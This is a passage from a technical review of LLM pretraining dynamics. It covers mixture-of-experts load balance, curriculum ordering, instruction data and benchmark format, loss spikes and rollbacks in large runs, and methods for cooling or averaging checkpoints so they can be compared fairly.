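$$64\sum_{j=1}^{64} f_j\,P_j$$

where $f_j$ is the share of assignments that go to sub-network $j$ and $P_j$ is the average probability that the router gives it. An even distribution gives 1.

When the researchers switched abruptly to mathematics, this quantity spiked and then subsided over about 80 steps. There was no comparable spike when they raised the share of mathematics gradually. Both versions had the same constant learning rate, so the abrupt switch caused the spike.

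At least the onset of the spike is the measurement fault again, rather than a sudden reorganisation of the model. The training log records the router's balance only on the text in the current batch. When the researchers tested the last checkpoint before the switch on held-out mathematics, the router already sent far too many tokens to a few sub-networks, although its balance on web text was nearly even. The switch made this existing imbalance visible in the log. The model changed afterwards, as the router learned to spread the mathematics more evenly.

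### The same text in a different order

Operators can also reorder the training text, which changes what a model sees at each point without adding or removing any text. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining: An Analysis of Learning Dynamics*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained Pythia models on 300 billion tokens in four orders. One order was random, and the others sorted the text samples by how frequent their words are, by the age at which people learn those words, or by the variety of their verbs. Architecture, learning rate and batch size were the same for all four orders.

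To look for developmental stages, Elgaar and Amiri used the same kind of five-state model as van der Wal and colleagues, fitted jointly to runs of the 14-million-parameter model in all four orders. The runs shared one sequence of states but differed in the time spent in each. Sorting by frequency kept models longer in the second state, and the other two curricula kept them longer in the third. They conclude that the curricula steady training within existing phases and do not create new ones.

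The shared sequence is evidence that these states don't depend on one particular data order, but all the runs had the same learning-rate schedule, so they can't show whether the states depend on the learning rate. The fifty runs of van der Wal and colleagues have the same limitation. The 14 weight statistics used to infer the states also include norms, which the schedule affects directly. Fitting one set of five states to all the runs may make their paths look more alike than they are.

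The claim about steadier training rests on two other measures. One is the gradient noise scale, which compares the variance of the gradient between batches with the size of the average gradient $G$:

$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{\lVert G\rVert^2}$$

$\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the batch gradients. In models with 14 to 70 million parameters, the noise scale was often higher with randomly ordered text than with sorted text. If the batches used to measure it came from the text the model was training on at the time, sorting could lower the measured noise scale without any change in the model, because neighbouring samples in sorted text resemble each other.

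The other measure avoids that problem because it depends only on the weights. For the output layer, let $p_i$ be the $i$-th of $r$ singular values divided by their sum. Then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{r} p_i\log(r\,p_i)$$

is zero when all the singular values are equal and grows as a few come to dominate. Late in training, it rose sharply in randomly ordered runs with up to 160 million parameters, while their loss got worse. The sorted runs had no such spike. By 410 million parameters, the difference had almost vanished. Late degeneration in a small model can therefore look like a final developmental stage, yet disappear with another data order or a larger model.

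Sorting also changed the mixture. Ordering by word frequency put more code and programming questions early, more medical abstracts in the middle and more web pages late, so the experiment can't separate the effect of linguistic difficulty from that of these shifts in subject. The direction of the order did matter, since reversing the verb-variety order in a small model removed much of its advantage in accuracy.

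Models that went through the same phases did not necessarily end up with the same abilities either. Sorting by verb variety improved accuracy on one type of question construction by about 9 points on average at the end of training, while sorting by frequency lowered accuracy by about 14 points on phrases such as "at most". A coarse sequence of states doesn't capture these differences in content.

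### New learning or a familiar format

A benchmark score can jump because the model has learned something new or because it has learned the format of the benchmark's questions. Li and colleagues at Bilibili tested this by training two branches from one checkpoint. In both, they lowered the learning rate over 50,000 steps while training on natural text with extra books, papers and encyclopedias. One branch's mixture also included 7% instruction data, which pairs questions or requests with answers.

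| Benchmark | Natural text | With 7% instruction data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 43.75 | 51.21 | +7.46 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 61.61 | 78.86 | +17.25 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 42.75 | 59.57 | +16.82 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 12.81 | 28.89 | +16.08 |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 12.20 | 18.29 | +6.09 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 63.21 | 57.80 | −5.41 |

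Scores rose sharply at the start of the cooldown in both branches. The differences in the table are in addition to that rise, and the learning-rate schedule can't explain them because both branches used the same one.

The scoring method suggests that format is part of the cause. For the science questions, Li and colleagues computed two scores, one from the probability of each answer's full text and one from the probability of its letter, and reported the higher. A model that learns to answer with a letter can gain many points this way without knowing more science. The score fell on HellaSwag, where the model picks the sentence that continues a passage, a task that natural text already trains it to do.

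The word-problem result is harder to interpret because the model has to write out a solution, and practice with worked answers could improve its reasoning as well as its presentation. The HellaSwag result is not stable. Of the two full models the team released, the one with instruction data scored 80.69 and the one without it scored 62.63, so the choice of instruction data or the length of the cooldown must also matter.

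One way to separate the explanations is to briefly train the checkpoints from before and after a jump on the same question-and-answer text about unrelated subjects. If the earlier checkpoint then scores as well as the later one, it already had the knowledge before the jump. If a gap remains, the model learned something between the two checkpoints. The jump in OLMo-2 1B's score on multiple-choice colour questions, which followed a final training phase with new data and a falling learning rate, would be a good case for this test.

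The main Bilibili run also contains a jump in benchmark scores that neither new data nor a cooldown can explain. For the first trillion tokens, the 1.9-billion-parameter model scored around 26 on MMLU and 27 on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark. Guessing among four options would give 25. Between 1.0 and 1.2 trillion tokens, the scores rose to about 33 and 36. The learning rate had been constant since a 100-step warmup, and the data mixture did not change.

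Li and colleagues have no explanation for the rise in scores, though they suggest that good data and a high, stable learning rate let the model improve before the decay. The rise is a better candidate for an intrinsic transition than most jumps in large runs, but it comes from a single run and spans about 50,000 steps. Scores would also stay near the level of guessing and then climb if the model had been gaining knowledge all along and only then learned to choose between lettered options. Scoring the same checkpoints by the probability of each answer's full text would test that. A second run with a different learning rate and data order would show whether the rise recurs.

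## Records of large runs: loss spikes, restarts and recoveries

The experiments so far changed training runs on purpose, but large runs also change in unplanned ways. The loss suddenly jumps, and the operators go back to an earlier checkpoint, skip some training text or lower the learning rate. Both the jump and the repair can look like a stage boundary to someone who studies the checkpoints later.

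Few developers publish enough detail to check this. The K2 Team, which trained the 70-billion-parameter model in *K2-V2*, is an exception. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the team describes six newer models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters and releases their training logs.

### How to count a spike

The team scores each step by how far its training loss $y_t$ lies above the recent level:

$$z_t = \frac{y_t - m_t}{1.4826\,\mathrm{MAD}_t}$$

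Here $m_t$ is the median loss over a trailing window covering 1% of the run, and $\mathrm{MAD}_t$ is the median distance of the losses in that window from their own rolling medians. A few extreme values hardly affect a median, so a spike barely raises the baseline it is compared with. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the noise is normally distributed. A spike starts when $z_t$ exceeds 5 and ends once $z_t$ has stayed below 2 for three steps.

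At one step of the 375-billion-parameter run, the loss jumped from a baseline of 0.89 to 1.07, a $z$ score of about 15. One unit of $z$ therefore corresponded to a loss difference of about 0.012, and any loss above roughly 0.95 would have counted as a spike.

Normally distributed noise would exceed a score of 5 only about once in 3.5 million steps, so it can't explain most of the spikes. A batch of unusually hard text could, because it raises the training loss for a step without any change in the model. The detector can't distinguish such a batch from a change in the model.

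Operators care more about how long a spike lasts than how high it goes. *Every FLOP Counts* (Ling Team, Ant Group, 2025), on a 290-billion-parameter model, reports that narrow spikes do little harm, while wide ones can damage stability and performance. The K2 Team likewise found that wide spikes sometimes lowered benchmark scores. In the 375-billion-parameter run, an automatic rollback required ten consecutive losses above 0.97, with at least one above 1.2, so the single-step jump to 1.07 would not have triggered it.

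A wide spike in the same run began at step 84,114. The loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. It was still above the baseline when that attempt ended at step 84,547. The run then resumed from step 82,001 and passed the same point without trouble.

### When spikes occur

The next table lists spikes on the accepted path (the chain of checkpoints that led to the final model) separately from spikes on erased branches, which the operators abandoned. A rollback here means going back more than 250 steps, the usual distance between checkpoints. The 375-billion-parameter model trained in two phases, each with its own step count.

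| Model | Learning rate after warmup | Steps | Spikes, accepted path | Spikes, erased branches | Share of all spikes in first 40% of run | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | Cosine decay | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 91% | 3 |
| 3.7B | Constant | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 46% | 1 |
| 7B | Constant | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43% | 43 |
| 32B | Constant | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 52% | 13 |
| 36B | Constant | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 67% | 5 |
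| 375B, phase 1 | Constant | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 49% | 29 |
| 375B, phase 2 | Constant | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 62% | 11 |

If spikes were equally likely throughout a run, 40% of them would come in the first 40% of the run. The share was not much higher in the runs with a constant learning rate. Nearly all the spikes came early in the 0.9-billion-parameter run and the K2-V2 run, which both had a cosine decay. In the K2-V2 run, they were most concentrated in the first 20%.

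The K2 Team suggests that a falling learning rate suppresses late spikes. Model size is an unlikely explanation, because the two cosine runs are at opposite ends of the size range, with 0.9 and 70 billion parameters. But the runs also differ in data and batch size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the learning rate.

The midtraining of the 375-billion-parameter model provides similar evidence. In its first stage, the learning rate fell linearly to a tenth of its peak, and the accepted path had 2 spikes in 32,500 steps. That is about 6 per 100,000 steps, compared with about 30 in phase 2 of pretraining. The data and context length also changed, so a branch run with only the learning rate lowered would be a better test.

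Smaller steps might be the only reason the second half of a cosine run has few loss spikes, so an observer could be wrong to take their rarity as a sign that the model had matured.

### What a published loss curve leaves out

Counting erased branches makes the largest model's drop in loss spikes from phase 1 to phase 2 look much larger. On the accepted path, the spike rate fell about 25%, from 40 to 30 per 100,000 steps. With erased branches included, it fell 64%, from 127 to 45. The second comparison somewhat overstates the change, because operators replayed some troublesome stretches many times and each replay could add another spike.

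A published loss curve may show only the segments of training that led to the final model. The K2-V2 team, for example, joined these segments into one curve and left out the ones it had discarded. That curve is an accurate history of the released parameters, but not of everything that happened during training.

An axis that counts only the tokens that contributed to the final model omits the training discarded in rollbacks, which can be substantial. The deepest rollback of the 375-billion-parameter model discarded 4,217 steps, or about 140 billion tokens. The deepest one in the 7-billion-parameter run discarded 22,124 steps, or about 440 billion tokens.

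Saved checkpoints can also miss a loss spike. The K2 Team deleted most older checkpoints to save storage and usually kept one every 5,000 steps. The wide spike at step 84,114 fell between two of these, so the kept checkpoints would not have included one from during the spike even without a rollback.

### Updates too large for the curvature

One explanation for spikes is that the curvature in some direction exceeds the stability limit described earlier, $2/\eta$. If the curvature is 5% above the limit, the loss from that direction grows by 21% per step. At that rate, an unnoticeable contribution of 0.001 nats would grow to 0.12 nats after 25 steps and 0.30 after 30. If the parameters then reach a flatter region, the growth stops and the loss can recover.

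This would explain why spikes are sudden and often brief, including those that Zhou and colleagues produced by shortening the warmup. But a largest curvature above the limit isn't enough to cause a spike, and doesn't by itself signal divergence. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) studied a small transformer at the edge of stability and found several curvatures 5 to 14% above $2/\eta$, while the curvature along the actual step still equaled $2/\eta$. Farid therefore calls a spike a bifurcation (a qualitative change in how a system behaves) only if there is evidence that some parameter crossed a stability threshold.

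Growth of this kind would leave little time for a warning, and the K2 Team found almost no warning in the gradient norm. They modelled the chance of a spike in the 375-billion-parameter run from the norm in the preceding steps. When the logarithm of the norm over the last ten steps was one standard deviation higher, the odds of a spike were 1.9 times as high in phase 1 and 1.8 times as high in phase 2. The norm 11 to 100 steps before a spike did not measurably help to predict it.

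Even the short warning is weak. On the accepted path of phase 1, a spike began about once every 2,500 steps. A norm two standard deviations above average would raise the chance of a spike starting at a given step to only about 1 in 700. The team also notes that the rise in the last ten steps may already be part of the spike.

### Adam and the scale of the embeddings

*K2-Horizon* also mentions a possible cause in optimisers such as Adam, on which AdamW is based. Adam keeps a running average $m$ of each parameter's gradient and another, $v$, of its square. It then moves the parameter by

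$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}$$

If the gradient suddenly grows and $v$ adjusts too slowly, the update becomes too large. Suppose a steady gradient becomes ten times as large, and each step replaces 10% of $m$ with new information. If each step replaces only 0.1% of $v$, a common default, the update soon reaches about five times its normal size. If each step replaces 5%, as in the K2-Horizon runs, the update peaks at about 11% above its normal size. A lag in $v$ is therefore a less convincing explanation for spikes in those runs, at least after a sudden jump of this kind.

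Another explanation concerns the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens when they enter the network. Takase, Kiyono and colleagues (2023), in *Spike No More*, start from the assumption that a sudden growth in the gradient causes the spike, and look for what allows such growth. Each feed-forward layer in a transformer adds its output to a copy of its input, called the shortcut. They show that the layer can enlarge a gradient passing back through it by a factor of at most about

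$$1+\frac{\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_x}\left(\sqrt d+\sqrt{d_{\text{ff}}}\right)^2$$

where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations of the layer's two weight matrices, $\sigma_x$ that of the shortcut, and $d$ and $d_{\text{ff}}$ the widths of the shortcut and the layer. Common initialisation schemes make the weights small, which helps, but also make the embeddings small, which doesn't. For a 24-layer model with $d = 2{,}048$ and $d_{\text{ff}} = 4d$, the bound at the first layer is about 38 if the shortcut is still as small as the embeddings. Multiplying the embeddings by $\sqrt d$, as the original transformer did, lowers it to about 1.8.

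In experiments on models with 350 million and 1.7 billion parameters, those with small weights and a large shortcut avoided spikes. The standard 1.7-billion-parameter model had several early spikes and diverged at about step 13,000. The derivation of the upper bound on the gradient simplifies the network, and a high bound doesn't mean the gradient will be large. Takase and colleagues also calculated the bound at the start of training, so it does little to explain spikes that occur hundreds of thousands of steps later.

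### Growing logits and lost precision

*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, October 2026) examines failures late in training. It focuses on the output logits, the scores a model gives every possible next token before converting them into probabilities. Adding the same number to all the logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, so in exact arithmetic the logits' average level doesn't matter.

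Adam lets that level drift. The output layer has one vector per token, and the gradients for these vectors sum to zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. Plain SGD therefore doesn't change the average vector. Adam divides each gradient by its own typical size, so the updates no longer sum to zero and the average can move a little at every step.

Rounding makes the drift harmful. Many large runs calculate in BF16, a 16-bit format that rounds numbers between 128 and 256 to the nearest whole number. Suppose two tokens have logits of 1.3 and 1.0, which makes the first 1.35 times as likely as the second. If drift adds 150 to both, they become 151.3 and 151.0. Both round to 151, so the two tokens become equally likely.

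Chen and colleagues tested this by changing only the precision of the output layer in models with 28 million parameters. Models that stored and computed this layer in BF16 failed first. Models that stored it in 32 bits but computed it in BF16, the usual practice in large runs, failed later. With 32 bits throughout, all five seeds remained stable even though their logits also grew, so the growth was harmful only in combination with rounding.

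Three remedies also prevented the failures in the BF16 models, and all three kept the rounding error small. One penalises logits that drift far from zero, another recentres the output vectors after each step, and the third trains the output layer by SGD with momentum instead of AdamW.

Chen and colleagues call these failures time-bomb spikes because the run looks healthy for a long time, then deteriorates permanently. Most spikes in K2-Horizon's largest model behaved differently, since half of those on the accepted path in phase 1 lasted four steps or fewer. The settings also differed. The 28-million-parameter models had no weight decay, which delays such failures, and a peak learning rate of 0.1, over 100 times the highest in K2-Horizon. Chen and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to larger models under normal conditions.

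Scores inside attention layers can also grow. Chen and colleagues normalised the queries and keys in all their runs to prevent this, so their experiments don't test it. They cite *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* (2026), which traces another delayed instability to rounding in the calculation of attention gradients.

### The trigger and the susceptibility

A spike often begins at a particular batch, so the text in that batch is an obvious possible cause. Chen and colleagues recount that the developers of Google's PaLM model tested this by replaying the same batches from different checkpoints, and the spikes did not recur. The text alone was therefore not enough to cause the spikes, though it may have triggered them only because the model and optimiser were already susceptible.

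An episode in the 375-billion-parameter run fits this account. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to 18. The operators resumed from step 199,500, and the loss spiked again at nearly the same step. Over ten resumes, six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked within the next few steps. The run got past this point only after the operators rolled it back to step 196,000.

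If the replay from step 196,000 used the same batches, small numerical differences over 3,500 steps were enough to make the model less vulnerable. The trouble soon returned. Operators resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times before a rollback to step 200,000 let the run continue.

Two K2-Horizon models, with 3.7 and 36 billion parameters, trained on identical batches at every step, with the same peak learning rate and weight decay, though their developers did not design this as a test of spikes. Counting both histories, the smaller model had 226 spikes and the larger had 33. The text can't explain this sevenfold difference, so something about the models must have made the smaller one more susceptible. The public logs could show whether the larger model's spikes fall on the same steps as some of the smaller one's, which would suggest that certain batches triggered spikes in both.

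Chen and colleagues tried to remove the triggers directly in models prone to short spikes. Ignoring the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss suppressed the visible spikes but made the models learn less well. Skipping the batches that set off spikes and restoring the optimiser's earlier state only postponed the next spike. Making the models less susceptible, by giving their normalisation layers adjustable scaling factors, worked much better and sharply reduced the spikes in five matched pairs of runs.

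Loss spikes can also come from hardware, such as the faulty accelerators the Ling Team reports. Retrying the step with the same data helps to identify these spikes. If the second attempt succeeds, a temporary hardware fault is a plausible cause.

### The marks that repairs leave

A rollback removes the spike from the accepted path, but the new branch never reaches exactly the same parameters as the old one. The model also has to repeat any improvement it made after the earlier checkpoint. If the operators skip the suspect batches, the model misses that text and may see later text at earlier steps than planned.

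Lowering the learning rate affects the loss curve differently. When a wide spike first appears, the Ling Team's system skips the update, saves the data and retries the step. If the spike persists, the system lowers the learning rate for that step. Such a brief cut should barely affect the rest of the curve. If operators kept the rate low for several thousand steps, the loss would drop as the jitter declined, then rise again after they restored the rate, which could look like a short developmental stage.

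Restarting without the optimiser's state can also disturb the loss. At the start of phase 2, the K2 Team kept the 375-billion-parameter model's weights but discarded Adam's averages, introduced a new data mixture and warmed the learning rate up again over 1,000 steps. The loss averaged 0.88 at the end of phase 1, 1.10 over the first 100 steps of phase 2 and 0.98 at its end. Because the data changed too, these figures don't show how much of the jump came from the restart. A boundary found there could be due to any of at least three imposed changes.

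### When a spike is a stage boundary

Most recorded spikes are not stage boundaries, because the loss soon returns to its earlier trend. The 375-billion-parameter run has 154 spikes on its accepted path, and the loss continued to fall between them. A temporary spike can still damage a particular ability, but detecting that would require measurements other than the loss.

A spike could instead be an irreversible change, after which the loss settles on a worse curve. To show this, operators would have to continue the damaged run and compare it with a branch that avoided the spike, but they usually roll back before they can make the comparison. The loss had still not recovered from the wide spike at step 84,114 when that branch ended 433 steps later, so nobody knows whether it would have. Time-bomb spikes are clearly documented as causing lasting damage, but only in small models, and the loss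 keeps rising instead of settling at a new level.

A lasting change in structure is the outcome closest to a developmental transition. The bump in the loss when induction heads form is an example, because the heads remain afterwards. The two outlier seeds in PolyPythias also had loss spikes, but the spikes may not have caused their unusual path through parameter states. The Ling Team reports that wide spikes in mixture-of-experts models can upset the balance between the sub-networks and that the imbalance then tends to grow, which would be a harmful structural change.

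Every rollback produces two branches that share a checkpoint, only one of which contains the spike. If operators kept training the abandoned branch until it recovered, researchers could compare the two at the same later step. Similar loss and internal mechanisms would suggest that the spike left no lasting trace. If the branches differed, the comparison would need to be repeated, because they can also diverge for other reasons.

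Benchmark scores can also drop sharply and recover without a spike in the loss. During midtraining of the 3.7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model, one checkpoint scored about 28 points lower than before on MMLU-Pro, an exam benchmark, and 15 points lower on arithmetic word problems. The loss did not spike at the same time, and by the next evaluated checkpoint both scores were higher than before the drop. An observer who had only the checkpoints up to the drop might have reported that the model had lost an ability. Re-evaluating the low-scoring checkpoint and testing its neighbours would help distinguish a brief change in the model from a fault in the measurement.

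The cause of most loss spikes in large runs is still unknown. In 2023, Takase and colleagues called the frequent failures of large pretraining runs a crucial unresolved question. In 2026, Chen and colleagues wrote that existing remedies address different possible sources of instability without necessarily identifying the one responsible. In experiments with numerical precision, they identified a cause in small models trained at high learning rates. To test whether the same cause applies in a large run, operators would have to record the output logits and rounding error before a spike, then resume from the same checkpoint with the output layer computed at higher precision.

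## Measuring checkpoints with the schedule's effect removed

Most people who study a finished model can't repeat its training. They have the checkpoints, and perhaps some of the original text and a little compute. They can still reduce the schedule's effect by cooling down every checkpoint in the same way, averaging neighbouring checkpoints, or plotting results against something other than training steps. Each method can also hide a real transition or create a false one.

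### The same cooldown for every checkpoint

A checkpoint from the plateau of a WSD run carries the jitter of a high learning rate, while the final model carries almost none. Giving every checkpoint its own short cooldown puts them on an equal footing:

1. Load the checkpoint together with the optimiser's running averages.
2. Lower the learning rate to zero over a fixed number of steps, with the same decay shape, batch size, weight decay and context length for every checkpoint.
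3. Train on the original data mixture, ideally on the same block of unused text each time.
4. Measure both the cooled copy and the original checkpoint.

The optimiser's settings must also match. According to *Towards Guided Descent* (2025), Dremov and colleagues found that AdamW's two averaging settings affected the result of a cooldown about as much as its shape did.

The cost depends mainly on how the cooldown's length is chosen. One option is to make it a fixed fraction $c$ of the whole shortened run, as *Joint Flow-Matching Posteriors for Overlapping LISA Galactic Binaries* (2026) does for a neural network in astrophysics. A cooldown that starts after $k$ tokens is then

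$$\frac{c\,k}{1-c}$$

tokens long. The other option is a fixed length. Suppose a run has ten checkpoints on its plateau, one every 100 billion tokens up to 1 trillion.

| Cooldown | Length for each checkpoint | Total for ten | Share of the original training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of each shortened run | 25 to 250 billion tokens | 1,375 billion | 138% |
| Fixed, long | 50 billion | 500 billion | 50% |
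| Fixed, short | 20 billion | 200 billion | 20% |

A fixed cooldown length takes less compute and is easier to interpret, because it adds the same amount of training to every checkpoint. However, a short cooldown may leave some of the jitter in place. Repeating the first and last cooldowns at 40 billion tokens each would add 80 billion tokens of training and show whether the length affects the comparison. The length needed depends on the kind of model. In *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* (2026), a convolutional network needed a cooldown of at least 35% of training to match a cosine schedule, a larger share than transformers usually need.

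Checkpoints from a cosine run are harder to treat equally because their learning rates have already fallen by different amounts. A cooldown of fixed length therefore adds less cumulative learning rate to later checkpoints.

Skipping the cooldown is sometimes good enough. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* applied a cooldown to its eight configurations. The loss changed by at most 0.017 in seven of them, and the ranking stayed mostly the same. In the eighth, the loss fell by 0.086, which moved that configuration just ahead of another. All eight were versions of one 150-million-parameter model trained repeatedly on the same small body of text, so the result may not carry over to checkpoints from a large run.

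### When cooling changed the conclusion

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, did pay for a separate cooldown from each checkpoint. They trained models of various sizes at a constant rate and used a linear decay for the last 20% of each run. They wanted to know how the best model size $P^*$ grows with the amount of computation $C$:

$$P^* \propto C^{\alpha}$$

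They compared cooled and uncooled checkpoints of a model that passes its predictions through a layer of concepts, some labelled by an automated system and others learned during training. In their text, $\alpha$ rises by 0.11, from 0.574 before the cooldown to 0.686 after it. With 100 times as much computation, the best model would be 14 times as large by the first figure and 24 times as large by the second. However, their table gives 0.503 for the cooled models, which would be a fall of 0.07. Their discussion describes larger models as optimal after cooling, which fits the 0.686 in the text.

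If the cooldown had lowered the loss equally for all model sizes, the best size at each budget would have stayed the same. A shift in $\alpha$ therefore means that the cooldown helped some sizes more than others. Subtracting a constant from every uncooled loss can't correct for that. Madsen and colleagues tried estimating the cooled losses with less compute, but the results were inconsistent across model sizes and types.

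One interpretability measure, the statistical dependence between the labelled concepts and the learned ones, changed much more. It fell from 30–80 before the cooldown to 5–20 after it, a 3- to 10-fold drop. Its trend with compute explained 14% of the variance before the cooldown and about 80% after. Three other interpretability measures barely changed, and the lowest loss at each compute budget changed by at most 0.11 nats.

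The falling learning rate may not have caused any of this. During the constant phase, the model received the assigned concept labels in place of its own predictions half the time. During the cooldown, Madsen and colleagues reduced that share to zero and changed how many concepts could be active at once. They attribute the large drop to these changes, which act directly on the quantities being compared. The study shows that cooled and uncooled checkpoints can support different conclusions, but not that the learning rate causes the difference. Cooling the study's plain models, which have no concept layer, would be a cleaner test.

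### What a cooldown can hide

A cooled copy shows what a checkpoint would become if training ended there, which may differ from what the checkpoint contained. For example, curvature rises during a cooldown no matter where on the plateau the cooldown starts. Cooling every checkpoint makes their curvatures comparable, but the values no longer describe the checkpoints as they were on the plateau.

A cooldown can also change when a transition appears to happen. Suppose a mechanism forms at 310 billion tokens in the original run. The checkpoint at 300 billion lacks it, but the mechanism may form during that checkpoint's 20-billion-token cooldown, making the transition seem to come before 300 billion. Or the falling learning rate may prevent the mechanism from forming, making the model seem further from the transition than it was.

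The original run's checkpoint at 320 billion tokens may serve as the control for this, because it was trained on as much text as the cooled copy but at the full learning rate. If both have the mechanism, the extra training is enough to explain it. If only the cooled copy has it, the cooldown either created the mechanism or removed jitter that was hiding it.

### Averaging neighbouring checkpoints

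Averaging checkpoints requires no further training. If several checkpoints jitter independently around the same slowly moving centre, their average lies closer to the centre than any one of them. Averaging four such checkpoints cuts the extra loss from jitter to a quarter. It is surprising that this works, since *ScheduleFree+* notes that averaging the weights of networks with such irregular loss surfaces "obviously shouldn't work". Averaging works most reliably late in a run.

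Averaging is related to a cooldown by simple algebra. In Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WSM*, which is short for warmup-stable and merge, the derivation starts from a weighted average of checkpoints $\theta_0$ to $\theta_k$, with weights $c_j$ that sum to 1. Let $d_i$ be the movement of the parameters from checkpoint $i-1$ to checkpoint $i$. Each checkpoint is then $\theta_0$ plus all the movements before it, and the average becomes

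$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} c_j\theta_j = \theta_0+\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,d_i, \qquad w_i=\sum_{j=i}^{k}c_j$$

The later a movement comes, the fewer checkpoints contain it and the smaller its weight. Averaging therefore shrinks later movements more than earlier ones, as a falling learning rate does. To imitate a particular decay, choose the $w_i$ to follow it and solve for the checkpoint weights:

$$c_k=w_k,\qquad c_j=w_j-w_{j+1},\qquad c_0=1-w_1$$

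With four checkpoints there are three movements:

| Decay to imitate | Weights of the movements | Weights of the checkpoints, oldest first |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.75, 0.50, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| 1-minus-square-root | 0.50, 0.29, 0.13 | 0.50, 0.21, 0.16, 0.13 |

A plain average thus corresponds to a linear decay. The 1-minus-square-root decay gives the oldest checkpoint the most weight. But SK Telecom used a weighting of that name for A.X K2 and describes it as favouring the most recent checkpoints. Anyone who publishes averaged measurements should therefore list the weights as well as the weighting's name.

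### Where the imitation stops

The algebra is exact, but it only rescales movements that the run made. Smaller steps would have taken the model to different weights, where its gradients would have been different. Suppose each interval halves the distance to a minimum, so that three checkpoints lie at distances 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Their plain average is 0.583. The equivalent decay takes two thirds of the first step and one third of the second, which is recomputed from the new position, and ends at 0.556.

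Wang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *QAM*, derive weights that remove this error when the loss is quadratic and the run has no noise. In the example, the weights are 2/9, 5/9 and 2/9, which do give 0.556. They also construct two loss surfaces on which training leaves the same checkpoints, with the same losses and gradients at each, but a decay would end in different places. No method that uses only the checkpoints can tell the two surfaces apart. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the report on the Ling 2.0 models, claims that merging can replicate any decay schedule, but this therefore holds only for the recorded movements, not for the training run that a decay would have produced.

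Averaging checkpoints from a constant-rate run often gives results close to those of a real decay. Tian and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model with 16.3 billion parameters at a constant rate, then ran real decays of 100 billion tokens from 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 trillion tokens. The benchmark scores of averages of four checkpoints, taken over 100 billion tokens, closely followed those of the decayed models. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison for continued training on long documents. In 25 configurations of a model with 245 million non-embedding parameters, single checkpoints from constant-rate runs had higher and noisier losses than matched runs with a linear decay, and averaging the last four checkpoints removed most of the gap. But the constant rate in these runs was only a tenth of the earlier peak,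 so there was less jitter to remove than on an ordinary plateau.

Both groups left the training run alone and used the averages for evaluation, as a study of checkpoints requires. NVIDIA did the same for *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), using averages instead of dedicated decay runs to track the model's quality. For each checkpoint, the developers could evaluate averages over three window lengths and keep the best. That is reasonable for choosing a model but not for finding stages, because switching window lengths between checkpoints can bend the quality curve.

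The gap between averages and single checkpoints narrowed once Nemotron's real decay began. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) also reports no decisive gain from averaging checkpoints from the cooldown. Averaging therefore corrects for the plateau, and applying it throughout a run changes the early checkpoints much more than the last ones. This is the intended effect when jitter is the problem. Averaging isn't enough for properties that depend on curvature, because the quantization experiments showed that averaged and cooled models differ in those properties.

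### How wide a window

Averaging checkpoints over a wider window cancels more noise but mixes models from more distant points in training. Tian and colleagues varied the number of checkpoints averaged within a fixed window of 80 billion tokens and got most of the gain with four. The mean benchmark score rose from 60.33 for a single checkpoint to 62.77 for two, 63.36 for four and 63.78 for eight, then fell slightly to 63.63 for sixteen.

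Averaging checkpoints over a very wide window can fail badly. Wang and colleagues averaged 40 checkpoints of a 9-billion-parameter model, spanning 1.56 trillion tokens. With the WSM averaging weights, the merged model stopped generating text properly. Its mathematics score was 33 to 36 points lower than with their own weights, which concentrate on the middle of the window. They warn against generalising from this failure. In short windows, scores from the two sets of weights typically differed by only about 0.35 points.

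For someone looking for stages, the greater danger is that averaging can blur a real transition. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) warns that a long window can mix models that function differently. The earlier toy model, in which a mechanism's strength is the product $abc$ of three components, shows how much this matters. Suppose all three components jump from 0.1 to 1 between two checkpoints, so that the mechanism's strength jumps from 0.001 to 1. In plain averages of four checkpoints, the strength changes like this:

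| Checkpoints in the window from after the jump | Each component | Strength of the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 0.100 | 0.001 |
| 1 of 4 | 0.325 | 0.034 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.550 | 0.166 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.775 | 0.465 |
| 4 of 4 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Averaging checkpoints makes an abrupt transition look gradual and late. When half the checkpoints in the window have the complete mechanism, the average has only a sixth of the mechanism's full strength. A real cooldown from a single checkpoint would avoid this problem because it would not mix models from before and after the jump.

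Pythia's checkpoints are too far apart for averaging to help with its early transitions. Five checkpoints at intervals of 1,000 steps span 8.4 billion tokens, more than the range in which induction heads usually form. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026), which analyses five-checkpoint windows without averaging them, starts its earliest window at step 2,000 to avoid the warmup. It also reports that the file for step 116,000 of the 1-billion-parameter model is wrong. Averaging would spread that error over several points of the curve.

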